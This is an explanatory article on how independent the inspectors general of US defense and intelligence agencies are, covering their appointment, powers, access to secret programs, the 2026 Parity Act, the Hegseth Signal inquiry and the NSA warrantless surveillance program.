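# Independence of inspectors general in defense and intelligence agencies

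## What an inspector general is and what independence means

An inspector general (IG) is an official inside a US government agency who audits and investigates that agency and reports to both its head and Congress. The IG looks for waste, fraud, abuse and mismanagement and recommends fixes. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) counts 70 federal bodies that had a statutory IG in July 2026. Seven of these IGs cover the main intelligence agencies and the Department of Defense, which the executive branch has also called the Department of War since 2025.

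Inspectors general conduct audits, inspections and investigations. An audit usually covers a whole program, an inspection one site or one aspect of a program, and an investigation a person's conduct. The inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs has used all three to examine veterans' waits for care. The office audited wait-time data at several medical centers in one regional network. It inspected scheduling, staffing and quality of care at a single facility in Anchorage, Alaska. It also investigated whether particular employees in Salisbury, North Carolina, had manipulated wait times to meet scheduling goals.

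Auditors follow the "Yellow Book", the government auditing standards written by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), while inspectors and investigators follow standards from the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE), the inspectors general's joint body. GAO has noted that an audit needs deeper evidence and documentation than an inspection. An investigation can lead directly to an indictment or a dismissal, while an audit normally ends in recommendations to management. The CIA's inspector general keeps a separate staff for each kind of work, according to the CIA's *Office of Inspector General*.

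### Where the offices came from

Congress created an inspector general of the Army in December 1777, according to a history by the National Security Agency's office of inspector general (NSA OIG). Civilian inspectors general came much later. The State Department got a statutory "Inspector General and Comptroller" in 1959, and the Agriculture Department got an administrative inspector general in 1962. The model that lasted came from the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, where congressional investigators in the 1970s found widespread mismanagement and weak audit units. A House committee recommended putting all audits and investigations under one official who would report directly to the Secretary and run no programs. Congress adopted that design for the department in 1976.

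Two years later, the Inspector General Act of 1978 extended it to 12 departments and agencies. The Senate committee behind the bill saw a conflict of interest wherever auditors work for the manager whose programs they audit. Hempowicz (2021), in *Testimony of Liz Hempowicz*, given for the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, recalls the committee's view that administrators naturally protect what they run. Congress therefore had inspectors general report to it as well as to their agency head, and Hempowicz describes them as the only executive branch officers who do so.

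Congress gave the Defense Department a statutory inspector general in 1982. The CIA resisted having one until the Iran-Contra scandal led Congress to create the post in 1989. In that affair, officials sold arms to Iran and sent money to Nicaraguan rebels despite legal bans on both. The CIA already had an internal inspector general, but the congressional committee that investigated the affair found that his office lacked "the manpower, resources, and tenacity to acquire key facts", a finding read out at a later hearing of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. In its own history of the office, the CIA attributes this weakness partly to the fact that inspectors, including the inspector general and his deputy, often went on to jobs in the units they had inspected.

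William Webster, then head of the CIA, opposed a statutory inspector general, and President George H. W. Bush signed the law reluctantly, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Bush Signs Bill Creating CIA Oversight Post* (1989). The law was a compromise, and Kaiser (1989), in *Inspector General in the CIA Compared to Other Statutory Inspectors General*, found that it gave the new office more autonomy than the old internal one but less than offices under the 1978 Act.

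Congress created the most recent of the large offices, that of the Intelligence Community Inspector General (IC IG), in the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2010. The IC IG works in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who heads the US intelligence community, and covers all programs within the DNI's responsibility. An earlier inspector general there had much less authority and covered only the DNI's own office. The same act brought four Defense Department intelligence agencies under the 1978 Act. In 2014 Congress made the inspectors general of two of them, the National Security Agency and the National Reconnaissance Office, presidential appointees.

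| Office | Statutory since | Who appoints the IG | Governing statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense | 1982 | President, with Senate consent | Inspector General Act (5 U.S.C. chapter 4) |
| Intelligence Community (IC IG) | 2010 | President, with Senate consent | 50 U.S.C. 3033 |
| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | 1989 | President, with Senate consent | 50 U.S.C. 3517 |
| National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications | 2010; presidential appointment since 2014 | President, with Senate consent | Inspector General Act |
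| National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs spy satellites | 2010; presidential appointment since 2014 | President, with Senate consent | Inspector General Act |
| Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) | 2010 | Head of the agency | Inspector General Act, 5 U.S.C. 415 |
| National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes imagery and maps | 2010 | Head of the agency | Inspector General Act, 5 U.S.C. 415 |

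The split in the third column comes from two legal categories. Section 401 of title 5 of the U.S. Code lists Defense, the NSA and the NRO as "establishments", a category that also includes the cabinet departments. Section 415 lists the DIA and NGA as "designated federal entities", which are mostly small bodies such as the Peace Corps and the National Endowment for the Arts. The CIA and the IC IG each come under their own statute rather than the 1978 Act.

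### Other overseers

The Army, Navy and Air Force also have inspectors general, but the Congressional Research Service leaves them out of its count because their structure and authority differ so much. A command inspector general is normally a serving officer who works for and reports to a commander, and who looks into readiness, discipline and soldiers' complaints. Command inspectors general don't have the separate line to Congress that the 1978 Act created.

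GAO is part of the legislative branch, and its auditors can follow a subject across many departments, while an inspector general mostly works within one. However, Hempowicz observes that inspectors general typically have freer access to executive-branch documents and staff than legislative-branch overseers do, though they sometimes have to fight for it.

Congressional committees can write law, cut a budget and question a cabinet secretary in public, which no auditor can do, but they often depend on someone inside an agency for the facts. That is why the 1989 dispute over the CIA inspector general's office was partly about access to reports. CIA Director William Webster had resisted giving the committees his inspector general's reports, and the bill guaranteed them access in most cases, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House OKs Bill for Independent CIA Watchdog*.

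Unlike an inspector general, a court can issue binding orders, but it can act only when someone brings a case. If a private company defies a subpoena from the IC IG, a federal district court can enforce it.

### Classification, compartments and special access programs

The government classifies information at three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, according to how much damage its disclosure could be expected to do. A security clearance means that officials have judged a person fit to handle material up to a given level. Even with a clearance, the person may see a file only if they need the information for a particular task.

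Access to some classified information requires more than a clearance. A compartment is a subdivision of classified information open only to people whom officials have approved by name. A special access program applies the same idea to an entire program, with stricter access controls than its classification level alone would require. Being "read in" means receiving formal approval and a briefing for a compartment or special access program. Someone with a Top Secret clearance may therefore be unaware that a program exists, even if a colleague with the same clearance knows about it.

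The law requires the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community to ensure that staff hold clearances suited to their duties, but a clearance alone does not give auditors access to information under further restrictions.

### Six questions about independence

Federal law and professional standards both require inspectors general to be independent, but the Congressional Research Service notes that independence has no standard definition. GAO once called it largely "a state of mind of the auditor", which an outsider cannot easily measure. Congress cannot create that state of mind by statute, but it can put an honest auditor in a position to act on it. Whether it has done so depends on six separate questions.

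1. Who appoints the officer? Gary Kepplinger, as GAO's general counsel, argued that independence grows with the distance between the appointing official and the agency under audit. Others reply that presidential appointment drags the post into politics. The rule does little, in any case, while the post stands empty. The law professor Anne Joseph O'Connell reported in Brookings' *Watchdogs at large* that by the end of July 2020 the CIA had gone five and a half years without a confirmed inspector general, and the Congressional Research Service describes persistently high vacancies across the government in 2025 and 2026. An acting inspector general, who fills the gap without Senate confirmation to the post, has the same statutory powers. CIGIE has nonetheless told Senate leaders that people will inevitably see a permanent one as more independent.

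2. What may the office examine? The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction, whom Congress authorized for that one effort, could follow all federal reconstruction money through every agency that spent it. The defense inspector general could examine only the Defense Department's share. No special inspector general of this sort operates today, so a program that several departments run together may have several auditors and none who sees the whole of it.

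3. What can the staff see? Jurisdiction over a program is worth little without its records. Congress provided in the U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* that classification or compartmentation is not by itself a sufficient reason to refuse the IC IG. That wording leaves room for other reasons, and in practice somebody still has to read the auditors in.

4. Who can stop the work? Under the 1978 Act an agency head generally may not block an audit or investigation. Congress made exceptions for national security, and they reach every office in the table above.

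5. Who receives the findings? Offices under the 1978 Act must post audit reports, or the releasable portion, on their websites within three days of giving the final version to the agency head. The CIA and IC IG statutes contain no such duty. For those two offices the main outside readers are the intelligence committees of the House and Senate, which makes the findings depend heavily on what a small number of legislators do with them.

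6. Who can remove the officer, or starve the office? Whoever appoints an inspector general in these agencies can also remove one, subject to a duty to notify Congress first. Early in 2025 President Trump removed 18 inspectors general without giving that notice. Money is a quieter instrument. Congress requires a separate appropriations account for inspectors general whom the President appoints, while those at the DIA and NGA draw on their agency's own account. Pressure can also come from outside the agency: in September 2025 the White House budget office declined to release CIGIE's funds, and the council all but closed for over a month. Several inspectors general lost their websites during that time, along with the online forms through which the public reports fraud.

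Suppose the Defense Department started a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across cognitive work, and ran it as a special access program. The department's inspector general has Senate confirmation, a separate budget and a staff with Top Secret clearances, but the program office gives only one auditor access, and only to the accounts. She can check what the project paid for computers, but she can't see the results of its safety tests or the list of people able to copy the finished system. The inspector general's appointment and funding are independent, but the office lacks the information it needs to judge whether the project is safe and secure.

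The same project could instead belong to a smaller agency whose director chose the inspector general. The whole audit team gets access within a week and finds that managers have been skipping tests. The director reads the draft report. He also controls the inspector general's budget and can remove him after writing to Congress. This office has full access but may not last the year. The two offices need different remedies, because a stronger removal law would not give the first one access and more briefings would not protect the second from its director.

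Real offices are uneven in the same way. The DIA's inspector general is less independent than the IC IG in appointment and removal, but more independent in who can halt his work. The head of the DIA appoints, supervises and can remove him, but cannot halt his audits. Section 415 of title 5 of the U.S. Code gives that power to the Secretary of Defense, one level up, who must consult the DNI and then explain the decision to four congressional committees within seven days. The President appoints the IC IG with the Senate's consent, and only the President can remove him. But the DNI, who supervises the IC IG and whose programs he examines, can stop his inquiries on national-security grounds.

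## Powers of the intelligence community and defense inspectors general

The inspectors general of the Intelligence Community and the Defense Department can open inquiries on their own initiative, demand records and question people under oath. They differ most in what they can do when a witness refuses to talk or may have committed a crime. The defense inspector general can subpoena some witnesses and employs criminal investigators. The intelligence inspector general can't subpoena testimony and has no criminal investigators, though Christopher Fox, who holds the post, has asked Congress for them. Neither office can order an agency to change anything.

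### Jurisdiction and overlap

The U.S. Code ties the intelligence community inspector general's jurisdiction to the "responsibility and authority" of the Director of National Intelligence. It covers work at all 18 agencies and offices in the intelligence community, while the defense inspector general covers one department. The Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026), for October 2025 to March 2026, estimates that the 18 agencies and offices have about 120,000 employees, contractors and military personnel and roughly $100 billion in programs.

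Most of those agencies already have an inspector general, and 12 inspectors general share oversight of the 18. A single NSA program could fall to the NSA's inspector general, the defense inspector general and the IC IG at once. When the IC IG and another inspector general both have jurisdiction, they must quickly decide which of them will take the case. If they can't agree, they may ask for help from the Intelligence Community Inspectors General Forum, which the IC IG chairs and all 12 belong to. The Forum can't give its members orders. If the dispute remains unresolved, it goes to the DNI and the head of the affected department, whose own programs may be under review. The inspector general who does the work must send the results to the others with jurisdiction.

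Coordination between inspectors general sometimes works. For example, the IC IG is coordinating with the Justice Department's inspector general on a review of how the FBI manages its confidential informants. But the semiannual report describes the arrangements as often insufficient, and Fox has told Congress that one agency's inspector general began reviewing a matter already before Fox without informing his office. He wants authority to set binding procedures for overlapping cases, with deadlines for sharing finished work and a designated lead office.

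The IC IG's work is also more concentrated on the DNI's own office, which houses the inspector general, than its wide jurisdiction suggests. Of the 318 complaints it received in those six months, 111 came from staff of the DNI's office, 17 from the NSA and 14 from the CIA. All 30 of its recommendations concerned the DNI's office. Of these, 21 followed from an audit of the office's financial statements and nine from an inspection of its continuity office, which plans for operating through emergencies. Projects at the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security were under way but produced no recommendations in that period.

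### The stages of an inquiry

An inspector general can open an inquiry on his own initiative or in response to a complaint or a request from Congress. The IC IG may take complaints from anyone about lawbreaking, mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority or a substantial danger to public health and safety. His staff normally test an allegation in a short preliminary review before opening a full investigation. To examine an agency outside the DNI's office, he must give its head reasonable notice and coordinate with its inspector general. His staff may then enter any place the agency occupies, unless the DNI has stopped the inquiry.

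Both offices have a statutory right to their agencies' records, and Congress specified "direct access" for the IC IG. In practice, his staff have no technical access to most records held outside the DNI's office. They have to ask someone in the agency to retrieve the files, and that person may work for or closely with the subject of the inquiry. Neither office can subpoena another part of the federal government. The IC IG also needs the DNI's concurrence to request information from a federal, state or local body he does not usually have access to.

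The power to question employees depends on the agency head in much the same way. The IC IG has a right of access to any employee of an intelligence agency or its contractors and can put them under oath. Someone who refuses to cooperate can lose a job or a contract, but only if the DNI acts, or another official does so on the DNI's recommendation. That threat should be enough to make a junior analyst cooperate, but it would do little against a DNI who declined to be interviewed, since only the President ranks above the DNI.

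Both inspectors general can subpoena documents from companies and private individuals, but only the defense inspector general can also subpoena testimony, under section 408(i) of title 5 of the U.S. Code. When Congress created this power, it exempted serving federal employees, so its main use is against contractors and former officials. The IC IG has no equivalent power, so a former official who now works for a contractor can decline to talk to him. He also may not issue a subpoena on behalf of an intelligence agency, which prevents the agencies from using his powers to collect private records for themselves. He issued no subpoenas between October 2025 and March 2026, although his office helped the Justice Department and other agencies obtain eight grand jury subpoenas.

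An inspector general who finds evidence of a federal crime must report it to the Attorney General, whose prosecutors decide whether to bring charges. The defense office's own criminal investigators can build the case first. The IC IG's investigators conduct administrative inquiries, which can lead to dismissal or the loss of a contract but not to arrest. They depend on the FBI or another agency's agents for criminal investigations.

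An inspector general's recommendations do not bind the agency, whose head may reject them or agree to them and then do nothing. The inspector general can only keep a public or classified record of what happened and tell Congress. The defense office marks a recommendation "unresolved" until managers agree to it or offer an acceptable alternative, "resolved" once they do, and "closed" after its staff verify the work. The IC IG closed 23 recommendations in the six months to March 2026 and had 84 still open at the end of that period.

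Managers can act quickly on an inspector general's recommendations when they agree with them. Acting on a hotline tip, the IC IG's staff inspected the DNI's continuity office before the President's State of the Union address on 24 February 2026. The chief operating officer accepted all nine recommendations and, based on interim feedback, had already made several of the changes before the speech.

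| Stage | IC IG | Defense inspector general |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | Programs within the DNI's responsibility and authority | The Defense Department |
| Opening a case | Own judgment, unless the DNI prohibits it | Own judgment, unless the Secretary prohibits it |
| Government records | Right of access, but no subpoena | Right of access, but no subpoena |
| Serving federal employees | Sworn interviews; the DNI must act against those who refuse | Sworn interviews, but no subpoena |
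| Documents from outsiders | Subpoena, which a court can enforce | Subpoena, which a court can enforce |
| Compelled testimony from outsiders | No | Yes, by subpoena |
| Arrests, warrants and firearms | No | Yes, through its criminal investigators |
| Suspected crimes | Report to the Attorney General | Report to the Attorney General |
| Recommendations | Not binding | Not binding |

### Fox's case for criminal investigators

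The Senate confirmed Fox as IC IG on 7 October 2025. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence scheduled a closed hearing on his office's effectiveness for 24 June 2026, with Fox and Aaron Lukas of the DNI's office as witnesses, according to Legis1 (2026). In his unclassified testimony for that hearing, *Statement for the Record*, Fox (2026) described three investigations that had stalled because his staff could not act alone.

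In February 2023 the office learned that an intelligence employee had bought illegal firearm components from a Chinese company. Its investigators had no law-enforcement powers, so they waited 19 months for a decision from the Justice Department, which declined to prosecute. The employee kept their job and clearance throughout. Customs officers found the items after detaining the employee for suspicious activity on a trip to Israel.

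Another case began in June 2021, when a contractor searched the security profiles of 159 people without authorization. The profiles contained personal histories and foreign contacts, which a foreign intelligence service could use to choose people to recruit. The office had to wait 16 months for coordination with the FBI before it could first interview the contractor, and removing the contractor from intelligence work took another 15 months.

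The longest delay involved a former senior official who had gone to work for a large intelligence contractor. The office opened its investigation in March 2021 because it suspected the official of contacting current employees to influence contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. The first interview took place in December 2024, 45 months later. Fox blamed his office's inability to compel testimony and slow coordination with the Justice Department. By the time Fox testified, a civil settlement was close.

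Fox argued that the FBI can't fill this gap alone. Its agents often don't know the compartments and unacknowledged programs involved, and his own staff lack training in criminal investigation, so possible crimes are often handled as administrative matters. He asked for a team of criminal investigators who understand classified programs and can preserve evidence before someone destroys it.

He supported the request with figures for the six months to March 2026.

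| Work, October 2025 to March 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| New hotline contacts | 1,177 |
| Referrals to other agencies | 134 |
| Investigations completed | 11 |
| Preliminary reviews | 8 |
| Audit and inspection reports | 5 |
| Recommendations in those reports | 30 |
| Urgent concern complaints (serious complaints meant for Congress) | 7 |
| Requests for outside review of reprisal cases | 5 |
| Government funds recovered | $58,757 |

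These are modest numbers for an office that oversees some $100 billion of activity, and Fox said that his staff have to triage. Many of the matters on the office's case list are small. Of the 11 completed investigations, two substantiated the allegations, one partly substantiated them and eight did not. One substantiated case concerned a contractor who took payment to get people through a project-management certification without taking the test. The other concerned an employee who promoted a private business on a Top Secret computer system. More staff would presumably help with larger cases, but the figures can't show how much of the shortfall comes from a lack of powers and how much from a lack of staff.

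The three delayed cases support Fox's argument only in part. With search and arrest powers, his investigators could have acted in the firearm parts case in early 2023, though federal prosecutors would still have decided whether to charge anyone. In the contractor's case, almost half of the 31 months came after the first interview, and removing a contractor is management's job. Fox also suggested that an inspector general with law-enforcement authority might have caught past abuses sooner, including the CIA's experiments on human subjects and its brutal interrogation of detainees after 2001. This is harder to accept, because Justice Department lawyers had approved the interrogation techniques in advance, and an inspector general who must take his cases to that department would have difficulty challenging techniques it had already declared lawful.

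### The Intelligence Community Inspector General Parity Act

On 9 June 2026, two weeks before the hearing, the House committee's chairman, Rick Crawford, introduced a bill to give Fox the investigators he wanted. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Intelligence Community Inspector General Parity Act of 2026* (2026), H.R. 9209, would apply section 406(f) of title 5, the law-enforcement clause of the Inspector General Act, to the IC IG's office. Designated staff could then carry firearms, make arrests, and seek and execute warrants. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a companion bill the same day, the U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Community Inspector General Parity Act of 2026* (2026), S. 4712.

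The sponsors' case rests partly on parity with other inspectors general. The House Intelligence Committee's announcement of the bill, *Crawford Grassley Act to Provide IC Inspector General with Critical Law Enforcement* (2026), lists 25 inspector general offices that already have these powers, from the Justice Department to the Railroad Retirement Board. (Defense is not on the list because its investigators draw their arrest powers from a separate law.) The committee also said that the Justice Department declines to investigate more than 75% of the IC IG's referrals, and that a significant reason is the difficulty of building a full case from classified material. It did not give the number of referrals, or the rate at which prosecutors decline cases from the 25 offices that do have criminal investigators. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how much the bill would lower the figure.

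The provision, which would give the IC IG law-enforcement powers, has since become part of the intelligence authorization act for fiscal year 2027, which the House Intelligence Committee (2026) approved on 20 July 2026. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) described these powers as the same ones that other cabinet-level inspectors general hold. After committee approval, the bill still needed votes in both chambers and the President's signature. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported its own version, S. 4615, on 5 August, and the two chambers would have to agree on a single text.

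Most public comment on the powers has come from supporters. Fox testified that the bill would let his investigators compel testimony, but neither H.R. 9209 nor S. 4712 contains any such power. Section 408(i), which gives it to the defense inspector general, is not among the provisions the bills would extend to him. The former official who went 45 months without an interview could therefore still refuse one. Fox has also described the agencies' control over their own computer systems as a cause of delay, and the power to make arrests would not give his staff access to those systems. His office says that would require money and technical work to build secure connections to the agencies' records.

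Giving the office armed investigators would also make it more dependent on the Justice Department, because prosecutors would decide whether to bring charges in more of its cases. That dependence matters little in a case of timesheet fraud by a contractor, but it matters more when the inquiry concerns a fellow cabinet member of the Attorney General.

### The inquiry into Secretary Hegseth's use of Signal

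The defense inspector general already has the powers that Fox wants, and in 2025 the office had to investigate the head of its own department. On 15 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used Signal, a commercial messaging app, to send details of upcoming air strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen to a group chat. The President's national security adviser had mistakenly invited the editor of *The Atlantic* to the 19-member chat, and the magazine published its first account on 24 March.

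Two days later the chairman and the ranking member of the Senate Armed Services Committee, who come from opposite parties, asked the acting inspector general, Steven Stebbins, for a review. Their letter contained six requests. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) took up five but not the sixth, a comparison with the policies of the White House, the intelligence agencies and other departments, because its jurisdiction covers only the Defense Department. Staff worked from April to October and interviewed 10 current and former officials under oath. They conducted the review as an evaluation, under the standards for inspections, and did not try to determine whether anyone had committed a crime.

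Hegseth declined to be interviewed or to hand over his personal phone. He provided a written statement on 25 July, four months after the request. The department supplied a partial copy of his messages, but the chat's settings had automatically deleted others, including those about the strikes. The department also held a fuller version that the White House Counsel's Office had compiled from participants' phones and public sources. It refused to give its own inspector general a copy, saying that the Defense Department had not created the record. The investigators relied on the transcript in *The Atlantic*, and might have had no full record if the national security adviser had not added a journalist to the chat.

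Even so, the investigators established that on the night before the strikes, the head of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, sent Hegseth's office an email marked Secret and not to be shared with foreign nationals. At 11:44 the next morning, about two hours before the first strikes began, Hegseth posted launch times, strike times and aircraft types that substantially restated the email. The investigators could match the two because Hegseth's message used the email's original times, which the commander had revised in a later email.

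Hegseth's position as Secretary of Defense protected him on the most damaging question, whether he had leaked classified information. He wrote that he had used only details that were unclassified or that he could safely declassify, and the inspector general's office accepted that a Secretary of Defense has the authority to make that decision for his department. But it concluded that he had broken a department instruction against using personal devices for official business and sending nonpublic information over unapproved apps. It also found that he and his office had failed to preserve the messages within the 20 days required by federal records law, and that his message had created a risk to the operation that could have led to harm to American pilots.

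The department's lawyers asked for changes before publication. A deputy general counsel questioned the accuracy of the magazine's transcript and offered additional context, including a justification for the missing records based on Hegseth's work and travel schedule. The counsel supplied no supporting documents. The inspector general's staff left these claims out of the findings but printed the comments in full at the back of the report.

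The report directed no recommendations at Hegseth. Its only recommendation was for Central Command's security office to review how staff mark individual paragraphs in classified emails. The inspector general closed it before publication, after the office showed that it already trained people to do this. Because officials across the department were using unapproved apps, the DoD Office of Inspector General addressed the problem in a companion report, *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025), which recommended better training for senior officials.

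The main report became public on 4 December 2025 (McBrien, 2025, *Pentagon Inspector General Releases Report on Hegseth’s Signal Use*). Hegseth's team claimed "total exoneration", while Democratic critics called the findings "damning", according to SAN's *‘Signalgate’ report lands today, intensifying fight over Hegseth’s messaging*. Each side had some support, since the office had upheld Hegseth's authority to declassify but found that he broke the rules.

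While the inquiry was still open, about two months before the report came out, Hegseth had also alleged that someone had "weaponized" the inspector general's office, according to Defense One's *Hegseth broke rules, DODIG concludes* (2025). At about the same time, Newhouse (2025) reported in *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence* that lawmakers from both parties expected the administration's moves on inspectors general to discourage whistleblowers and weaken the offices. Stebbins, the acting inspector general, still published the findings.

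More legal power would probably not have changed much. A subpoena cannot be used to compel testimony from a serving federal employee, and the Secretary himself would normally discipline an official who refused to cooperate with the defense inspector general. The inspector general's office could still question his aides, compare emails and publish what it learned.

The defense inspector general can also exert influence by publishing reports. In September 2026 Platte Moring, whom President Trump appointed and the Senate confirmed to the post, issued a report with two colleagues on the first four months of the war with Iran. Goldsmith (2026), in *Inspectors General Live!*, observes that the report included information the administration had withheld from the public and contradicted important parts of its account of the war.

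## Access to secret programs

Congress has given inspectors general a broad legal right to the records of secret programs. An inspector general must also know that a program exists to request access, and must be read in before examining it. The officials who control the program usually decide whom to read in.

After President George W. Bush began a warrantless surveillance program in October 2001, the NSA's inspector general waited ten months for access to it, and the Justice Department's inspector general waited more than five years to get his staff cleared. The CIA's inspector general learned of his agency's secret interrogation program much sooner, and his office produced a detailed account of it.

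### The right to records

The U.S. Code gives the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community "direct access" to all records and other materials related to programs within his responsibilities. An agency cannot deny him access solely because material is classified or compartmented, but it could still argue that a file lies outside his responsibilities or that another statute restricts it. Congress also set no deadline, so officials could accept his right to access and then take months to give his staff access.

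The defense inspector general's right of access comes from section 406(a) of title 5, the general access clause of the Inspector General Act. It grants "timely access" to all records available to the department that relate to its programs and operations. The clause does not mention compartmented programs or exempt them.

Neither clause gives the inspector general control over security approvals. For example, the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community has the final say on hiring for his office, but Congress excluded some security decisions about the people he hires from that authority.

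In *Additional Pre-Hearing Questions for Mr. Christopher Fox*, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence asked Fox before his confirmation what he would do if an agency refused him access. He answered that he would first try to understand the refusal and resolve it directly, then work with the DNI's general counsel, then go to the head of the agency or the DNI. If all of that failed, he would consider a report to Congress and start talking to committee staff. None of these steps involves a court, because he cannot subpoena a federal agency. Several of the people he would turn to might also have taken part in the refusal.

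The Inspector General of the Intelligence Community must certify twice a year whether he has had full and direct access to the information he needs. The Director of National Intelligence then has 30 days to send the report containing that certification to the congressional intelligence committees. Congress is therefore regularly warned when an agency has refused a request. However, an inspector general who doesn't know that a program exists could truthfully report that no agency had refused him anything.

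### Special access programs and waivers

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, allows only a few senior officials, including the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence, to create a special access program. The official must find that the information faces an exceptional threat or is exceptionally vulnerable, and that the normal rules for its classification level would not protect it well enough. Some of these programs are "unacknowledged", meaning the government conceals their existence as well as their contents.

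Section 119 of title 10 requires the Secretary of Defense to report every year on the department's special access programs and their budgets. The department can't start a new program until 30 days after it notifies the House and Senate armed services and appropriations committees.

The Secretary may waive parts of these requirements case by case if he decides that including the information would harm national security. A program under such a waiver is called a "waived" program. The Secretary must still give the information and his reasons to the chair and senior minority member of each defense committee, eight legislators in all. Other committee members may know nothing about the program.

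A waiver limits what Congress learns, but it doesn't change the inspector general's right to records under section 406. Officials give him access to a waived program as they would to any other, by reading in members of his staff. The department's 2010 directive on special access programs required him to keep a group of staff trained for this work, which should shorten the wait once his office asks for access. But under section 119 the Secretary reports to Congress, not to the inspector general, and only eight legislators could ask whether he had seen a waived program.

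### The warrantless surveillance program

On 4 October 2001 President Bush authorized the NSA to conduct surveillance inside the United States without court orders. The *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), by the Offices of Inspectors General of five agencies, describes the part of the program that the government has acknowledged. The NSA intercepted communications into and out of the country when it had a reasonable basis to conclude that one party belonged to al-Qa'ida or a related group. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 normally required an order from a special court for such interceptions. The President signed 43 authorizations before the program ended in January 2007, when its last activities moved under court supervision.

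The White House kept the list of people with access. Alberto Gonzales, then White House counsel, later told investigators that the President himself decided every request to give access to someone who didn't work on operations. At the Justice Department, John Yoo wrote the opinions that defended the program. He worked in the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law allows. His supervisor, Jay Bybee, never gained access and learned of Yoo's work from the news. At first, some of the CIA analysts who wrote the threat assessments supporting each renewal didn't know what the assessments were for.

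| Date | Who gained access |
|---|---|
| October 2001 | 80 to 90 NSA staff, the Attorney General, Yoo, and the leaders of the two intelligence committees |
| January 2002 | The Justice Department's counsel for intelligence policy and the presiding judge of the FISA court |
| 13 August 2002 | The NSA's inspector general |
| Between May and December 2003 | Yoo's successor on the program, Patrick Philbin, and Bybee's successor, Jack Goldsmith |
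| Early 2004 | The Deputy Attorney General, James Comey |
| Mid-2004 | The first Justice Department lawyers responsible for terrorism prosecutions |
| November 2006 | Staff of the Justice Department's inspector general |

The President had signed nine authorizations for the President's Surveillance Program by the time the NSA's inspector general gained access to it. The inspector general's office later reviewed its own part in the program, and the government released that review in the same volume as the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Report on Review of the President's Surveillance Program* (2009).

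The office could not determine exactly why it had waited so long for access. *Stellar Wind and the Intelligence Oversight Board Reports*, a blog post by emptywheel that quotes a draft of the review, reports that the NSA's general counsel attributed the delay to the President, who would not allow the briefing. One suggested reason is that the President wanted to wait until the agency had a permanent inspector general instead of an acting one. But the post notes that Joel Brenner had taken the job in April 2002, four months before he gained access.

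Brenner had no statutory right of access, because the 1978 Act did not cover his office until 2010. The office might have a stronger claim today. But the Act already covered the Justice Department's inspector general, and his staff waited much longer for access.

#### What the NSA's inspector general could see

The inspector general's access to the program led to changes at the NSA. In December 2002 the inspector general advised the agency's director, Michael Hayden, to give written authority to the units that ran the program, and Hayden issued the first authorization letter the following March. The inspector general's office issued its first report on the program in February 2003, more than 16 months after the program began. By 2009 its reports had led to 11 recommendations, and managers had carried out 10 of them.

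One of these reviews, in 2005, compared the American phone numbers and internet identifiers that officials had approved for interception with those the NSA was actually intercepting. The lists didn't match. Staff had left some entries in place after deciding to remove them, had never begun intercepting others, and had added some through typing errors. The government has blacked out the number of errors. Managers corrected the errors and began checking the two lists against each other. A 2006 review was more favorable. The office concluded from a random sample, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of the domestic targets had a link to al-Qa'ida, its associates or another international terrorist threat inside the country.

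These reviews tested whether the NSA had followed the President's orders but could not test whether the orders were lawful, because the White House would not let the inspector general read the legal opinions. On 8 December 2003, a week after announcing a review of the program, he and a deputy general counsel of the NSA asked Philbin at the Justice Department for access. Emptywheel's *Working Thread NSA IG Report* (2013) recounts from the draft review that the Vice President's counsel, David Addington, unexpectedly attended the meeting. Addington refused and said that any request had to come from Hayden. The next day the inspector general asked Hayden in writing to seek Addington's permission.

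The NSA's general counsel had little more access. At one point Addington read him a few paragraphs of an opinion over a secure telephone line. By contrast, about 3,000 people had been briefed on the program by January 2007.

After Goldsmith and Philbin gained access, they found problems in Yoo's opinions. Yoo had argued that FISA couldn't restrict the President's power to conduct searches for national security. He did not discuss the section of FISA that allows surveillance without a warrant for 15 days after Congress declares war, which suggests that Congress meant the law to apply in wartime. He also left out *Youngstown*, the 1952 Supreme Court case on the limits of presidential power in wartime. Goldsmith and Philbin also found that Yoo had misdescribed some of what the NSA was doing.

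By 8 March 2004 the Justice Department had concluded that John Yoo's legal memoranda did not cover the surveillance program, according to the department's Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department of Justice's Involvement with the President's Surveillance Program* (2009). Deputy Attorney General James Comey, acting for the hospitalized Attorney General, John Ashcroft, refused to certify the next authorization. White House Counsel Alberto Gonzales signed in Comey's place, and several senior officials considered resigning before the White House agreed to changes.

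#### The Justice Department's inspector general

The *New York Times* revealed the wiretapping program in December 2005. Glenn Fine, the Justice Department's inspector general, turned down a request to investigate and referred it to the department's Office of Professional Responsibility, which examines the conduct of its lawyers. The office could not get security clearances, and in July 2006 Attorney General Alberto Gonzales told the Senate Judiciary Committee that President Bush had personally blocked them. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush Blocked Internal Justice Probe of Wiretaps* reported that the committee's chairman, Arlen Specter, saw a double standard because other department lawyers had received clearances to defend the program.

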